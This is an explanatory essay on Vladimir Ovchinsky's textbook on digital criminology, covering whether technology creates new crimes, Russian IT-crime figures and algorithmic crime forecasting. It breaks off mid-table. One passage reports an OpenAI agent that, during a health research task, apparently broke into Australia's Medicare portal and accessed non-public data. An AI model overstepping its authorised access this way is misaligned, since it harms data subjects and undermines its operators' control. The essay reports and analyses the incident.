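# Vladimir Ovchinsky's "Criminology of the Digital World" and the theory of crime in the digital era

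## The book, its author and the criminology it addresses

*Criminology of the Digital World* («Криминология цифрового мира») is a 2018 Russian university textbook about crime in a society that runs on computers and networks. Its author, Vladimir Ovchinsky, is a criminologist and retired police general. Criminology is the study of crime as a social phenomenon: how much of it there is, why it happens, who commits it and how to prevent it. Criminal law, a neighbouring subject, defines which acts are crimes and how they are punished. Ovchinsky argues that digital technology changes both crime itself and the way criminologists study it.

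### The book

The Moscow publisher Norma brought the book out together with INFRA-M. Gracheva, Malikov and Chuchaev (2020), in *Preventing Deviations in the Digital World by Criminal Law Means*, list a 2018 issue of 352 pages. Romanova (2021), in *Theoretical Problems of Contemporary Criminology in Russia*, a master's syllabus at the Far Eastern Federal University in Vladivostok, lists the book under 2020, with the same publishers and page count and the ISBN 978-5-91768-896-1.

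The 2020 issue is most likely the 2018 text with a new year on the title page. Romanova's entry does not call it a second edition, although she notes the edition number of several other books on the same list. Norma has reissued at least one other textbook in this way. The 2014 issue of *Criminology*, a general textbook edited by A. I. Dolgova, was a fourth edition of 1,008 pages, and Romanova lists the 2020 issue with the same edition number and page count.

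Ovchinsky's book is a textbook, though people often mistakenly call it a monograph. Romanova records the subtitle "textbook for master's programmes" (*учебник для магистратуры*), and so does Komlev, in *From digitalization of society to cybercrime, cyber deviance and the development of digital deviantology*. In a Russian academic monograph, a scholar defends his own position to other specialists. Russkevich's *Criminal Law and "Digital Crime"* (2022) is a monograph on a closely related subject. He writes for researchers, teachers and practising lawyers as well as students, and drafts a resolution on computer crime for the Supreme Court to adopt.

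RANEPA's *Subject, Methodology and Methods, and History of Criminology*, a course text from the Russian presidential academy of public administration, distinguishes criminologists, who study crime, from students, who study criminology. The textbook author organizes the results of research and adapts them for teaching. A statement in Ovchinsky's textbook is therefore, by default, a report of what others have found, and it needs to be traced to its source before anyone treats it as a research finding.

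Ovchinsky's book is labelled "for master's programmes", but Russian law students normally meet criminology earlier, in the bachelor's degree or the "specialist" degree, a longer single-stage qualification. RANEPA places the general course at those two levels. Publishers print the level on the cover, and Kozachenko and Korsakov's *Criminology* (2018) was written expressly for bachelor's and specialist students. A master's course can skip the basics. Romanova's has no lectures. Of its 108 academic hours, full-time students spend 36 in practical classes, where they answer questions in colloquia and present essays, 45 on independent study and 27 preparing for an oral exam. The course aims to prepare graduates to carry out criminological research themselves, forecast crime and write recommendations for preventing it. Textbooks at this level can cover unsettled questions, and the digital side of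 crime was unsettled in 2018. The interior ministry's management academy published its study guide *Digital Criminology* only in 2021.

This account of the book's contents relies on quotations by other scholars, not on a direct reading of any chapter. According to Gracheva and colleagues, Ovchinsky mentions on page 121 the December 2013 theft of data on about 70 million payment cards from an American chain, and on page 153 he describes a murder committed using hacked hospital equipment. His other writing is good evidence of what he thinks, but weaker evidence of what he included in the textbook.

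### Ovchinsky's career

Ovchinsky was born into a professor's family in Moscow in 1955 and graduated with honours from the interior ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976. He spent the next ten years in the police of Moscow Oblast, the region around the capital, then did research at the ministry's All-Russian Research Institute from 1986 to 1992. He was an assistant to the interior minister from 1995 to 1997 and headed the Russian bureau of Interpol, which exchanges requests and information with police forces abroad, from 1997 to 1999.

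He then left state service to work as a journalist at the newspaper *Moskovskiye Novosti* and later as a vice-president of the aluminium company SUAL. From 2004 to 2011 he was adviser to the chairman of the Constitutional Court. He has also held the title of adviser to the interior minister, though the dates of that appointment are less certain than the others. He has the rank of major general and the higher Russian doctorate in law.

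Ovchinsky made his career in policing and law, and none of his posts was in computing. His Interpol years probably matter most for the book, because the bureau dealt only with cross-border offences, which computer networks make much easier to commit.

Ovchinsky also belongs to the Izborsky Club, a circle of conservative intellectuals founded in 2012. *In Search of Consensus* (Dolgina, 2025) quotes the club's description of itself as a synthesis of Russian believers in a strong state, from socialists to monarchists. *The "Izborsk Club"* (Sukhankin, 2021) describes its members as outspoken anti-Westerners, ultra-conservative intellectuals and representatives of nationalist elites, and the club as a key driver of anti-Western thinking in Russian policy. Ovchinsky's membership is relevant to his writing on geopolitics and Western technology companies. It proves nothing about the textbook, and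 neither of the two passages quoted from the textbook is political.

Ovchinsky wrote many of his texts on technology with Elena Larina. Of their joint books, *Digital Revolution* (2022) has the firmest date. Its subtitle refers to the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence and the "internet of everything". The book came out four years after the textbook, so it is not evidence of what Ovchinsky thought in 2018. *Criminological Forecasting of Cross-border Digital Crime* (2021) cites a joint work closer to that date, from 2017, for the view that the threats from new, digital forms of economic crime are so diverse that only a joint effort by the whole of society can counter them.

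### The four subjects of Russian criminology

Russian textbooks divide criminology into four subjects, and a course usually follows the same order. RANEPA gives a standard version:

- **Crime** (*преступность*) is the mass of offences that people commit in a given territory over a given period. Criminologists describe its level, its make-up and its trend.
- **The causes of crime** include social, psychological and cultural influences that push people towards offending, together with the conditions that let those influences work.
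- **The offender** is a bundle of demographic, psychological and social traits, which criminologists sort into types. Victims usually come under this heading as well.
- **Prevention** covers everything that the state and society do to remove the causes or blunt their effect.

RANEPA adds a fifth item, the social cost of crime, but the four are the core.

Criminologists take their list of offences from the criminal code, so they can miss crimes when the code lags behind technology. For example, under Article 163 of the Russian code, as Gracheva and colleagues read it in 2020, a demand for money is extortion if it comes with a threat of violence, of damage to property or of disclosing shameful information. Computer files are not property under the civil code, so the article does not cover a criminal who locks a company's files and threatens to destroy them unless it pays. Prosecutors have to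 charge him with offences against computer information instead. Gracheva and colleagues want the legislature to close this gap. Until it does, counts of extortion will omit these cases.

### Cybercrime, digital crime and latent crime

*Cybercrime* is crime that targets computer systems or data, or that depends on them. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, used a program that encrypts a victim's files and spreads by itself through networks. In four days it disabled more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In some hospitals it encrypted every device, including medical equipment. Estimates of the damage range from $4 billion to $8 billion.

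*Digital crime* is a broader Russian term for any offence committed using information technology. Suppose a thief sends an email that appears to come from a bank, collects the card number and PIN that the victim types into a fake web page, and empties the account. Although the method is new, Gracheva and colleagues would charge this as theft from a bank account. Russkevich uses "digital crimes" as another name for crimes that involve information and communication technology, and separates offences against computer information, which have their own chapter in the criminal code, from offences elsewhere in the code that people now commit with a computer or phone.

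A count of digital crime includes a lot of fraud and theft that a count of cybercrime leaves out, so the digital crime count can rise steeply even when the number of attacks on computers stays level.

*Latent crime* is crime that happens but never enters official statistics. A murder described on page 153 of Ovchinsky's book shows how technology could add to it. In 2016, he writes, a patient in intensive care died because a drip delivered a lethal mixture instead of the prescribed drug. A gang had hired a programmer to break into the software that dispensed medicines automatically. The police learned of the crime by luck, because the programmer talked about it in a closed chat group that included a police informer. Without the informer, the death would probably have been attributed to illness or a technical fault.

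The passage as quoted names no city, hospital or court case, which is weak support for such a striking story. It explains the idea of latency well, but it does not show how often such killings occur. Official figures cannot show this either, because latent crimes go unrecorded.

### What a criminology of the digital world would have to change

The definition of crime is the first to become hard to apply, because it depends on a territory and a period. WannaCry had victims in 150 countries, and the definition doesn't settle whether Russia should count one offence, one for each infected Russian computer, or none if the attackers were abroad. Smaller harms also go uncounted, because victims may not know there is anything to report to the police. *Criminological Forecasting of Cross-border Digital Crime* describes a program that in February 2018 ran on more than 4,000 websites and illegally used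 up to 40 per cent of visitors' computing power to generate cryptocurrency. Most of those visitors presumably noticed a slow computer at most. Because of difficulties like these, *Development Of Criminological Law In The Context Of Digitalization* (2021) calls for better ways of estimating the quantity of crime, as a basis for predicting it.

In explaining the causes of digital crime, the emphasis moves towards the victim's behaviour. After reviewing five famous attacks, Gracheva and colleagues conclude that computers generally have adequate protection and become vulnerable when victims open fraudulent emails, plug in unchecked memory sticks or join unsafe Wi-Fi networks. This explanation fits some of the five attacks better than others. Stuxnet, which wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, travelled on memory sticks, and the Dark Hotel spyware reached hotel guests over Wi-Fi. But the makers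 of NotPetya hid it inside financial software that businesses had good reason to trust, and it is hard to see what those businesses did wrong. Careless users are part of the explanation, but a criminologist would also have to study the software supply chain, which is an unfamiliar subject for a discipline that developed around social and psychological causes.

The offender becomes harder to describe when several people divide the work. In the hospital story, one party wanted the death and another broke into the software, and neither needed to go near the patient. Work is similarly divided in the market for stolen card data, where sellers offer malware for payment terminals and, separately, access to terminals where a buyer can install it. Anyone profiling "the cybercriminal" has to specify which of these people they mean. Such profiles are also biased towards offenders whom the police catch.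 The programmer in Ovchinsky's example came to their attention because he could not keep quiet.

Finally, prevention depends more on companies. Gracheva and colleagues cite a 2017 report in which the security firm Trend Micro counted more than 83,000 industrial robots that outsiders could reach over the internet, about 5,000 of them with no check on who was giving the commands. The police can do little about that compared with the manufacturers. Gracheva and colleagues want the law to hold manufacturers liable if they leave their software unprotected.

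It is debatable whether all this calls for a new criminology or just a new chapter in the old one, and Russian syllabuses offer support for both views. In Romanova's, cybercrime is the last of thirteen essay themes, after subjects such as violent crime, corruption and terrorism, and students ask the usual questions about it: what it is, who commits it, why, who the victims are and what to do. TUSUR, a university in Tomsk, has a master's course on the subject, *Digital Criminology* (2023), with 144 hours and nine topics. One topic is prevention work with potential victims, and another, on the current state of digital crime, includes latent digital crime. Even there, the main headings are the old four with the word "digital" added. The four subjects therefore seem to apply online too, but it is harder to say how much of what criminologists have learned about each still holds there.

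## Does digital technology create new kinds of crime?

Ovchinsky thinks digital technology does create new kinds of crime, and he said so before he published the textbook. In 2015, as an adviser to the interior minister, he took part in a round table that the PIR Center, a Russian think tank on international security, published as *High-Tech Crime*. He did not set out a formal argument there, but his remarks and the textbook passages that other scholars cite contain most of one. The argument is that technology spreads to offenders and changes the scale, cost and organisation of crime, which leads to offences that older categories do not cover.

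### From cheap technology to new offences

Ovchinsky cited Stewart Baker, a former head of policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, to show that technology spreads to offenders. By Ovchinsky's account, Baker compared crime levels over 120 years with how far the price of a new technology fell and how widely people adopted it. Ovchinsky's textbook applies a similar idea to artificial intelligence. On page 150 of the 2024 printing, cited in Rashitkhanov's *Transformation of Crime under the Influence of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he writes that criminals have plenty of tools to build on because almost every open-source AI project is a "container", a platform to which anyone can attach outside programs, services and databases. The 2018 and 2024 printings both have 352 pages, so the passage probably dates from 2018.

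Another speaker at the PIR Center round table, Ilya Sachkov, head of the security firm Group-IB, gave good evidence for this step. He said a set of stolen card data sold for about $10. Sellers of malware offered licences and round-the-clock support in several languages, so their customers needed no technical knowledge.

Ovchinsky used a United Nations study of 21 countries to compare the scale of cybercrime and traditional crime. Between 1 and 5 per cent of people had fallen victim to traditional crimes such as theft and robbery, and up to 17 or 18 per cent to card fraud, identity theft and similar offences. He concluded that cybercrime had almost four times as many victims. That ratio compares the highest figure for each type of crime. The 18 per cent may come from a single country, so the typical gap could be much smaller.

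Ovchinsky's view of how technology changes the organisation of crime is inferred here from the textbook's example of a hospital killing, in which a gang hired a programmer. Sachkov similarly described groups whose members live in several countries and may never meet. But Efremova (2025), in *Criminological Characteristics of Computer Crime and New Methods of Preventing It*, found that people who commit offences against computer information in Russia mostly act alone. Both accounts may be right, because someone who buys ready-made malware appears in court records as a lone offender even though he depends on a seller and a support desk abroad.

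The final step, that older categories miss the new offences, is also partly a reconstruction. Ovchinsky said in 2015 that new forms of crime were appearing while the police, the banks and society were still focused on the past. But the shortcomings he listed were in training, countermeasures, equipment and staffing. He did not say that the criminal code failed to cover the new offences, and his examples were theft from banks, terrorism and other violence, all much older than computers. Police can run short of staff when a familiar offence becomes common, so these shortcomings do not show that the offences are new.

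### Three meanings of "new crime"

Whether the conclusion holds depends on what counts as new. People use the phrase for three different things:

- an old offence by new means, such as fraud over a video call;
- an offence against a digital system, where the offender damages or misuses the computer, the data or the AI model itself;
- harm that an AI system does although no person intended it.

Russian lawyers already draw part of this distinction. *Social Conditionality of the Criminal-Law Protection of Relations Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the law journal of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, distinguishes acts people commit using AI systems from acts against those systems. Unintended harm needs a separate category because it may have no offender.

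**Telephone fraud with a cloned voice** is an old crime committed with new technology. Rashitkhanov describes one of the first confirmed cases, in which fraudsters imitated the voice of the head of a German company and got its British subsidiary, an energy firm, to send $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary. In Russia, fraudsters have tried to deceive theatre directors by imitating the mayor of Moscow. Existing fraud law covers both cases, since someone lied to get money. The new technology makes more difference to victims. Gracheva and colleagues blame many attacks on careless users, but a manager who recognises his superior's voice has made a check that used to be reliable.

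**An attack on an AI model** is an offence against a digital system. Aleksandr Volevodz heads the criminal law department at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university. He uses the word "neurocrime" for both the criminal use of neural networks and attacks on them, according to the legal news agency RAPSI's *AI Has Become Not Only a Tool of Fraudsters but Also a Target* (2026). He thinks neurocrime goes beyond ordinary cybercrime because the AI itself can be the target.

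That alone does not make the offence new. Suppose an attacker breaks into a bank's server and alters the model that flags suspicious payments. He has changed computer data without permission, which a chapter of the Russian criminal code already covers. A law against unauthorised access fits badly if he instead sends the model misleading inputs through a channel open to every customer, because he alters no file and enters no closed system. If he makes money from it, prosecutors can probably charge him with fraud. If he only wants the model to fail, the law may have a gap, and of the three cases, this one best supports Ovchinsky's claim.

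The Medicare breach is a case of unintended harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026), officials said the agent accessed public and non-public data during a health research task, and on this account nobody had told it to break in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the breach became public in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

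If a person had done the same thing on purpose, it would be an ordinary case of unauthorised access, but here it is hard to say who the offender is. The agent cannot stand trial, because criminal law does not treat software as a person. Whoever set the task wanted health research, and is at most guilty of carelessness, if there was reason to expect that the agent would go too far. That leaves the company, which some specialists want prosecuted, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Australian prosecutors can charge a company with a crime, but Russian law does not allow this, so in a similar case Russian prosecutors would have to find a particular person whose carelessness let it happen.

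Careless people have always caused fires and road deaths, and the law has rules for them. Breaking into a database was different, because hardly anyone could do it by accident. Of the three cases, the Medicare breach fits the older categories worst, but it gives little support to Ovchinsky's argument, which starts from technology spreading to offenders. In this case there may have been no offender.

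### Rashitkhanov on how AI changes crime

Ruslan Rashitkhanov, who heads a legal research laboratory at Gubkin University in Moscow, takes the opposite view to Ovchinsky and argues that no new crimes have appeared, "at least for now". He writes that fraud remains fraud whether it is committed face to face, by telephone or with AI, and that the same is true of every other offence. He submitted his article in May 2025, a year before the Medicare breach.

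What AI does change, in his account, is how people commit crimes. He describes seven directions:

1. Offenders automate repetitive work. They can send more than a thousand phishing letters a minute instead of five.
2. They forge documents, voices and video. One service, OnlyFake, sold false passports and driving licences for $15 each and could produce up to 20,000 a day.
3. They use AI to get past spam filters and other defences.
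4. They ask it for advice, as they would ask a consultant.
5. They tailor their approach to each victim with leaked personal data. In 2024 alone, 710 million records about Russians became public.
6. They may lose control of the AI during a crime.
7. They may build AI systems solely for crime.

As an example of loss of control, Rashitkhanov imagines a chatbot that fraudsters set up to persuade people to hand over money. When a victim does not respond, the program starts threatening to kill him. The fraudsters did not intend the threats, but they did intend a crime, so it is easy to say that they should answer for the threats. All seven directions assume that there is a criminal behind the machine, so the Medicare breach does not obviously fit any of them.

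Rashitkhanov argues that criminologists have studied how AI could help to prevent crime but have done too little work on how it affects crime itself. Legal scholars define AI in contradictory ways, and he thinks that both a better definition and the criminal use of deepfakes (AI forgeries of a person's face or voice) need separate studies. The largest gap in the research is measurement, and his article does not fill it. Its evidence consists mainly of press reports and imagined situations, and it includes no count of offences that involved AI. He nevertheless expects such offences to grow "in geometric progression", especially the latent ones. That part of the forecast could not be checked against police records, because latent offences do not appear in them.

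### Familiar crime at a new scale

The statistics support Rashitkhanov's point that digital crime consists mostly of familiar kinds of crime. *Russia Registers Fewest IT Crimes in Half a Year since the Start of the Special Military Operation* (Popov, 2026) reports that 67.2 per cent of the IT offences Russian police registered in the first half of 2026 were theft or fraud and 9.5 per cent were drug offences. *Analysis of Trends in the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Activity* (Starostenko, 2024) gives a similar share for remote theft, about 70 per cent.

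This objection is strong for a criminal lawyer deciding whether the code needs new articles. Some lawyers still want them, including Ekaterina Torkunova, a professor at MGIMO, who has proposed a separate offence for crimes that use AI (RAPSI, 2026, *Torkunova Proposes a Separate Offence*). The objection is weaker in criminology, which studies offences in aggregate. A large enough change in the number of offences changes what criminologists study, even if each act is of an old kind.

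Scale also seems to matter for practical reasons. Police normally investigate one complaint at a time, which stops working when there are very many small thefts. At the PIR Center round table, Sachkov said that the police had specialists only for the largest groups, and that nobody would pursue the theft of 300 roubles from a mobile phone. Ovchinsky added that cybercrime investigations took a year or longer, although the ministry had increased its number of experts by a third. A thief who takes a little from each of many people is therefore fairly safe. Russkevich argues in *Palingenesis of Criminal Law in the Conditions of Digital Reality* that technological change has left criminal law unable to perform its basic functions, which can happen even if every harmful act is already illegal.

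Automation may also change who offends. Rashitkhanov suggests that people find it easier to cheat a victim they never meet, because the harm seems abstract and the machine appears to do the work. If so, AI would draw in people who would not have lied to someone's face. The idea is plausible, but he offers no data for it. Researchers could test it by interviewing convicted fraudsters.

Digital technology also makes it easier to commit crimes at a distance. In October 2026 Igor Krasnov, chairman of Russia's Supreme Court, said that the digital environment had created threats that did not exist before and that it was no longer possible to divide by country, according to Lenta.ru's *Criminal Threats of Artificial Intelligence Named in Russia* (2026). Cross-border fraud is old, but a fraudster could not previously reach victims in a hundred countries in an afternoon. All of this supports a weaker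 version of Ovchinsky's conclusion, in which digital technology has changed crime a great deal but mostly without creating new offences.

### What the Russian figures show

The interior ministry's count of "IT crimes" covers roughly the same offences as the broad term "digital crime". Popov gives the totals for the first six months of each year:

| January–June | Registered IT crimes | Change on a year earlier |
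|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 249,000 | – |
| 2023 | 318,500 | +28% |
| 2024 | 368,800 | +16% |
| 2025 | 371,400 | +1% |
| 2026 | 252,900 | −32% |

His headline calls the 2026 figure the lowest since the start of the war in Ukraine, but his figure for 2022 is slightly lower. The decline continued, with the ministry reporting a fall of 31.5 per cent for January to September 2026, according to ComNews' *Interior Ministry Reports a Fall in IT Crimes over Nine Months* (2026).

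Digital offences fell much more than other crime. Their share of all registered crime dropped from 39.5 to 32.1 per cent, which implies that other crime fell by only about 6 per cent. Theft and fraud committed with information technology fell by 25.6 per cent, and drug offences by 62.2 per cent. Police discover most drug offences themselves, so the steep drop may reflect changes in what they looked for or how they recorded it more than a change in how many people sold drugs.

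The amount of registered crime also depends on how many victims report it. At the round table in 2015, Elena Larina, Ovchinsky's frequent co-author, said that 15 to 20 per cent of victims of computer crime go to the police, compared with 80 to 90 per cent of victims of traditional crime. If the share for computer crime dropped from 20 to 14 per cent, registered computer crime would fall by 30 per cent even if the number of offences stayed the same.

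New laws can also change the crime figures. The number of teenagers involved in cybercrime in Russia rose by 30 per cent in 2026. The interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, attributed this partly to new liability for handing over payment cards and phone numbers for use in illegal schemes, according to Kommersant's *Number of Teenage Cybercriminals in Russia Up 30% in 2026* (2026). Some of these teenagers may therefore have been counted only for acts that were not crimes the year before.

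The totals count the offences the police registered, not the harm those offences caused. Efremova puts the damage from computer crime in 2020–2023 at more than 210 billion roubles, while the number of offences grew by a third. The breakdown Popov reports does not list AI separately, so it cannot show whether AI has made crime more common.

### Ovchinsky's forecasts

Four of Ovchinsky's forecasts are clearly worded and have an approximate date, but none describes a new offence precisely enough for a legislator to define it. He may be more specific elsewhere in his many writings.

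| Date | Forecast | Could it have proved wrong? | Was it already happening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A "wave" of high-tech crime in the coming years, which the state, the banks and civil society will not be able to handle | Hardly: he gave no figure or deadline | Yes, card fraud was already widespread |
| 2015 | A cyberattack "may end" in an explosion at a nuclear plant or the loss of all technological infrastructure | No: he said only that it may happen | In part: Stuxnet had wrecked centrifuges in Iran |
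| Probably 2018 | Criminals can build powerful AI platforms from open-source projects | Only in part: he set no deadline | Unclear |
| 2015 | Traditional crime "will not go anywhere" | Yes | Yes |

Ovchinsky took the forecast of a "wave" from Baker and said that Baker had proved it, but "proved" is too strong a word for any forecast. Registered IT crime in Russia did rise by about half between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2025. The claim that institutions would not cope looks weaker after 2026, if the fall in registered offences reflects a real fall in crime.

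No publicly known cyberattack has caused an explosion at a nuclear plant. But WannaCry disabled hospital equipment in 2017, so the general worry about cyberattacks on infrastructure was reasonable.

The passage about open-source AI is more accurate about what criminals could do than about what they have done. Rashitkhanov found no proven use of a criminal AI system comparable with the well-known ones, although offenders were adapting existing language models. He thinks the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek supports Ovchinsky, because its developers, unlike all earlier ones, published their code. DeepSeek was not the first, since Meta had let people download its Llama models from 2023. If anything, this strengthens Ovchinsky's case, because criminals had the materials earlier than Rashitkhanov supposed.

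Ovchinsky correctly predicted that traditional crime would persist, which few people would have doubted. In the same 2015 discussion, Larina made the much bolder forecast that in the very near future practically every criminal would be a computer criminal and almost all illegal activity would move online. Eleven years later, about two thirds of registered crime in Russia involves no information technology.

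## Algorithms as a way to study and predict crime

The second claim of Ovchinsky's book is that criminologists must themselves work with large data sets and algorithms. It is hard to tell what he means by this in practice, because the textbook passages that other scholars quote concern attacks, a murder and criminals' access to AI, and none describes a research method. His use of Baker's work comparing crime levels with the price of technology comes closest, but that comparison requires only long series of figures, not an algorithm. Ovchinsky's known warnings are about criminals acquiring technology, not about errors in police software.

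Other Russian criminologists have since addressed the question. In *Computational (Algorithmic) Criminology*, Sudakova (2026) directly links the discipline's problem of method to the importance it gives to computation.

### Crime in general, places and persons

A general forecast, such as Baker's, estimates how much crime a country or region will have, and of what kinds. Officials can use such forecasts to plan budgets and staffing.

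Place-based forecasts identify the streets, stations or hours in which offences are likely. *Using Artificial Intelligence for Forecasting Offenses and Crimes in Transport* (Zlokazov and Sarkhoshyan, 2025) describes the most common form, a hot-spot map. Analysts draw the map from incident reports and may add residents' complaints and signs of neglect, such as vandalised buildings.

Forecasts about people assign scores to individuals or groups. One common score is a weighted sum of fixed facts, such as the seriousness of a person's past offences and the sentence they received. A mistake in such a forecast may put an individual under suspicion for something they have not done.

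Police also use AI for two tasks that are easy to confuse with prediction. They use face recognition to find people who are already wanted, and offender profiling to infer from a crime what the unknown offender is like.

Forecasting where crimes will happen works poorly for digital crime, Ovchinsky's subject. Unlike a burglar, who has to come to the street, a telephone fraudster can work from another country, and the only address in the case file may be the victim's.

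### How an algorithmic forecast works

Thefts from passengers at a railway station, one of Zlokazov and Sarkhoshyan's examples, show the steps:

1. Police collect records of past thefts, correct errors and fill gaps. Thefts that nobody reported are missing from the start.
2. Analysts choose the variables. They might divide the station into zones (ticket office, waiting room, restaurant, security check) and describe each by its passenger flow, lighting and guards.
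3. A program fits a model, adjusting the weight of each variable until the results match the past thefts as closely as possible. Analysts hold back some of the records and check the model on those, because a model can fit old cases perfectly and fail on new ones.
4. The model gives a risk estimate for each zone and hour, for example a 3 per cent chance of a theft in the waiting room on Friday between six and seven.
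5. A commander decides whether that risk justifies a patrol. This is a judgement about priorities, and the model cannot supply it.
6. Officers record the thefts they find, and analysts use the new records to fit the next model.

The check in the third step is easy to get wrong when offences are rare. If a theft happens in one zone-hour out of a hundred, a model that always predicts "no theft" is right 99 per cent of the time but predicts none of the thefts. Analysts therefore also need to measure the share of actual thefts that the model predicted and the share of its theft predictions that were correct.

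### Two districts and a hundred patrols

The sixth step can mislead the police even when the software works perfectly. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and each patrol uncovers one offence. The police chief sends 60 patrols to the first district and 40 to the second, perhaps out of habit, so the records show 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. If he allocates next month's patrols in proportion to those records, he sends 60 and 40 again and gets the same figures. He will never learn from his records that crime is equal in the two districts, because 40 offences in the first and 60 in the second stay latent.

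A district with *p* of the 100 patrols has *p* of the 100 recorded offences, so it again receives *p* per cent of the patrols the next month. The calculation does not use the true number of offences. A split of 90 and 10 would also repeat itself. If the chief instead moves ten more patrols each month to the district with more recorded crime, that district has all 100 patrols after four months, and the other appears to have no crime.

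In the example, the police learn of offences only through patrols, which is roughly true of drug dealing but not of burglary. Suppose victims report 30 offences in each district and patrols uncover another 60 in one and 40 in the other. The records then contain 90 and 70 offences, so the next split of patrols is about 56 to 44, the one after that is 54 to 46, and the split keeps moving towards equality. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that the police discover themselves. It does less harm when victims report offences, provided that they do so equally often in both districts.

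A victim survey makes that proviso unnecessary. Researchers ask a random sample of residents what crimes they experienced over the past year, whether or not they told the police, so the answers do not depend on where the patrols went. In the example, the survey would show equal crime, and the chief could see that his records reflect where he sent patrols.

But surveys need large samples. If 100 of a district's 10,000 residents were victims, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, give or take three, which is too few to tell a safe district from a moderately dangerous one. Surveys also miss drug dealing, because no victim comes forward, and drug dealing is where the loop is worst.

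Ovchinsky relied on figures of this kind when he compared cybercrime with traditional crime. If Larina was right that few victims of computer crime go to the police, there is little alternative to such figures.

Turobov, Chumakova and Vecherin (2019) reviewed systems in countries including the United States, China and Japan in *International Experience in the Use of Mathematical and Statistical Algorithms for Crime Forecasting*. They concluded that historical crime data often contain racial, sexual and contextual biases. They also found that forecasts lose statistical significance when an algorithm leaves out a society's social, cultural and political features, which is a reason not to import a finished model from abroad.

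### Denisov's case against the Russian records

Denisov (2023), in *Chasing Yesterday*, argues that Russian agencies lack the data to build a reliable system. He studies serial violent crime, where software could help by linking cases that separate police departments treat as unrelated. He interviewed fifteen officers who worked with crime data: nine from prosecutors' offices, four from the Investigative Committee (which handles murder and other grave crimes), and two from the interior ministry.

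Denisov's main objection is that a model cannot learn from variables that officers do not record. On the statistical card for a murder, officers enter the cause of death using a medical classification that gives hanging, strangulation and suffocation the same code. The card has no proper place for behaviour that links one crime to another. A senior Moscow prosecutor told him that officers could enter such details only in the general summary of the case, where they were hard to search.

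Denisov also thinks the official definition of a serial crime is faulty. A 2022 order of the Prosecutor General requires that the crimes are "not covered by one intent". Alexander Pichushkin, known as the Bitsa maniac, planned to kill as many people as possible, so Denisov concludes that the order would not count him as a serial offender. This reading seems too strict because the order also covers acts that forensic evidence links to one another. But if two lawyers can disagree about whether Pichushkin counts, the clerks who fill in the cards will probably disagree too.

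Equipment and staffing were also poor. Seven of the nine prosecutors and two of the four Investigative Committee officers complained that the prosecutors' statistical system kept freezing. The prosecutors' plan called for an AI module between 2018 and 2020, but none of the fifteen officers had heard of it. The Investigative Committee's headquarters and the interior ministry each had about five investigators specialising in serial crime.

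Denisov estimates that Russia identifies about twenty series of murders a year, equal to 0.17–0.18 per cent of all murders, compared with 0.7–2.8 per cent in several Western countries. He attributes the gap to series that Russian investigators miss. Part of the gap may arise because he appears to divide the number of series by the number of murders, although each series has at least two victims.

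Denisov's study relies on only fifteen interviews, and he tested no software. But the interior ministry agrees with him about staffing. In its 2020 research plan, it acknowledged that its institutes lacked the people and resources for work on big data and AI. His argument is strongest for the crimes he studied. A map of bicycle thefts needs little more than the place and time of each theft, but a model of serial murder would have few cases to learn from even if officers filled in every card perfectly.

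Denisov is open to prediction, but he wants the agencies to add machine learning only after they define serial crime, assemble and study a data set, and build a program that links cases.

### The case for prediction

Supporters point to the limits of human analysts. Zhuzhlov (2025), in *Possibilities of Using Artificial Intelligence in Crime Prevention*, points out that older police databases store and retrieve information but do not detect hidden connections in it. Machine learning can compare far more factors than an investigator could, and he hopes it will let the police act before a crime instead of after it.

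Ovchinsky's main example is PredPol, an American program that divides a city into squares and estimates the probability of crime in each. He writes that experts credit it with a significant fall in crime. However, Gubko, Novogonskaya and colleagues report in *AI and Administration of Justice in Russia* that the studies confirming its effectiveness came from its developers or researchers affiliated with them, and that commercial secrecy makes an independent check almost impossible. Zhuzhlov reviews such systems and recommends them, but tests none himself. He concedes that forecasts give only probabilities and that the underlying data may be biased.

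Zlokazov and Sarkhoshyan, one at the interior ministry's university in St Petersburg and the other in the transport police, make a more detailed proposal. They match types of neural network to police tasks, such as estimating the risk of theft in each zone of a station or picking out passengers who may be carrying drugs. To pick out these passengers, the network would compare ticket bookings, passport checks and camera footage with the features of couriers the police had already caught.

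The patrol problem also arises when the network selects people to search. If officers have mostly searched young men travelling alone, most of the known couriers will be such men, and the network will recommend searching more of them. The rarity of couriers makes the problem worse. Suppose ten of 100,000 passengers carry drugs, and the system flags nine of those ten and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags about 1,000 innocent people along with the nine couriers, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people police stop is carrying drugs.

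Zlokazov and Sarkhoshyan report no data set, trained model or measured accuracy, so their article is an untested plan. It also makes a basic technical error in claiming that adding layers to a network reduces the risk of overfitting (learning old cases too closely to handle new ones). Extra layers normally increase that risk. The journal retracted the article on 26 June 2026, and the retraction stamp gives no reason.

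The most impressive accuracy figures come from the Investigative Committee. Gubko and colleagues cite an interview in which the head of its forensic centre described software that predicts a serial rapist's age, criminal record, family status and distance from home. He put its accuracy above 90 per cent for some of these traits. He said that a separate program, which links crimes into series, uses a database of more than a thousand serial crimes, but Gubko and colleagues mention no data set for the profiling software. In a 2021 article, the criminologist A. A. Bessonov also applied machine learning to serial crime, using data on 1,068 sexual crimes by 186 offenders.

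Denisov criticises that article because Bessonov does not mention checking his models on separate test cases. Even if Bessonov held back a fifth of the offenders for testing, he would have only 37 people, and a score of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The Investigative Committee's figure of 90 per cent also means little without a baseline. If nine in ten of the offenders it tested were unmarried, a program could reach 90 per cent on that trait by predicting "unmarried" every time.

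### What Russian police and investigators use

By 2023 the police had working systems for mapping crime and recognising faces, while the more ambitious tools were still being tested or planned.

| System | Purpose | Status | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow crime map | Shows hot spots | In use by 2023 | Official figures, with no independent test |
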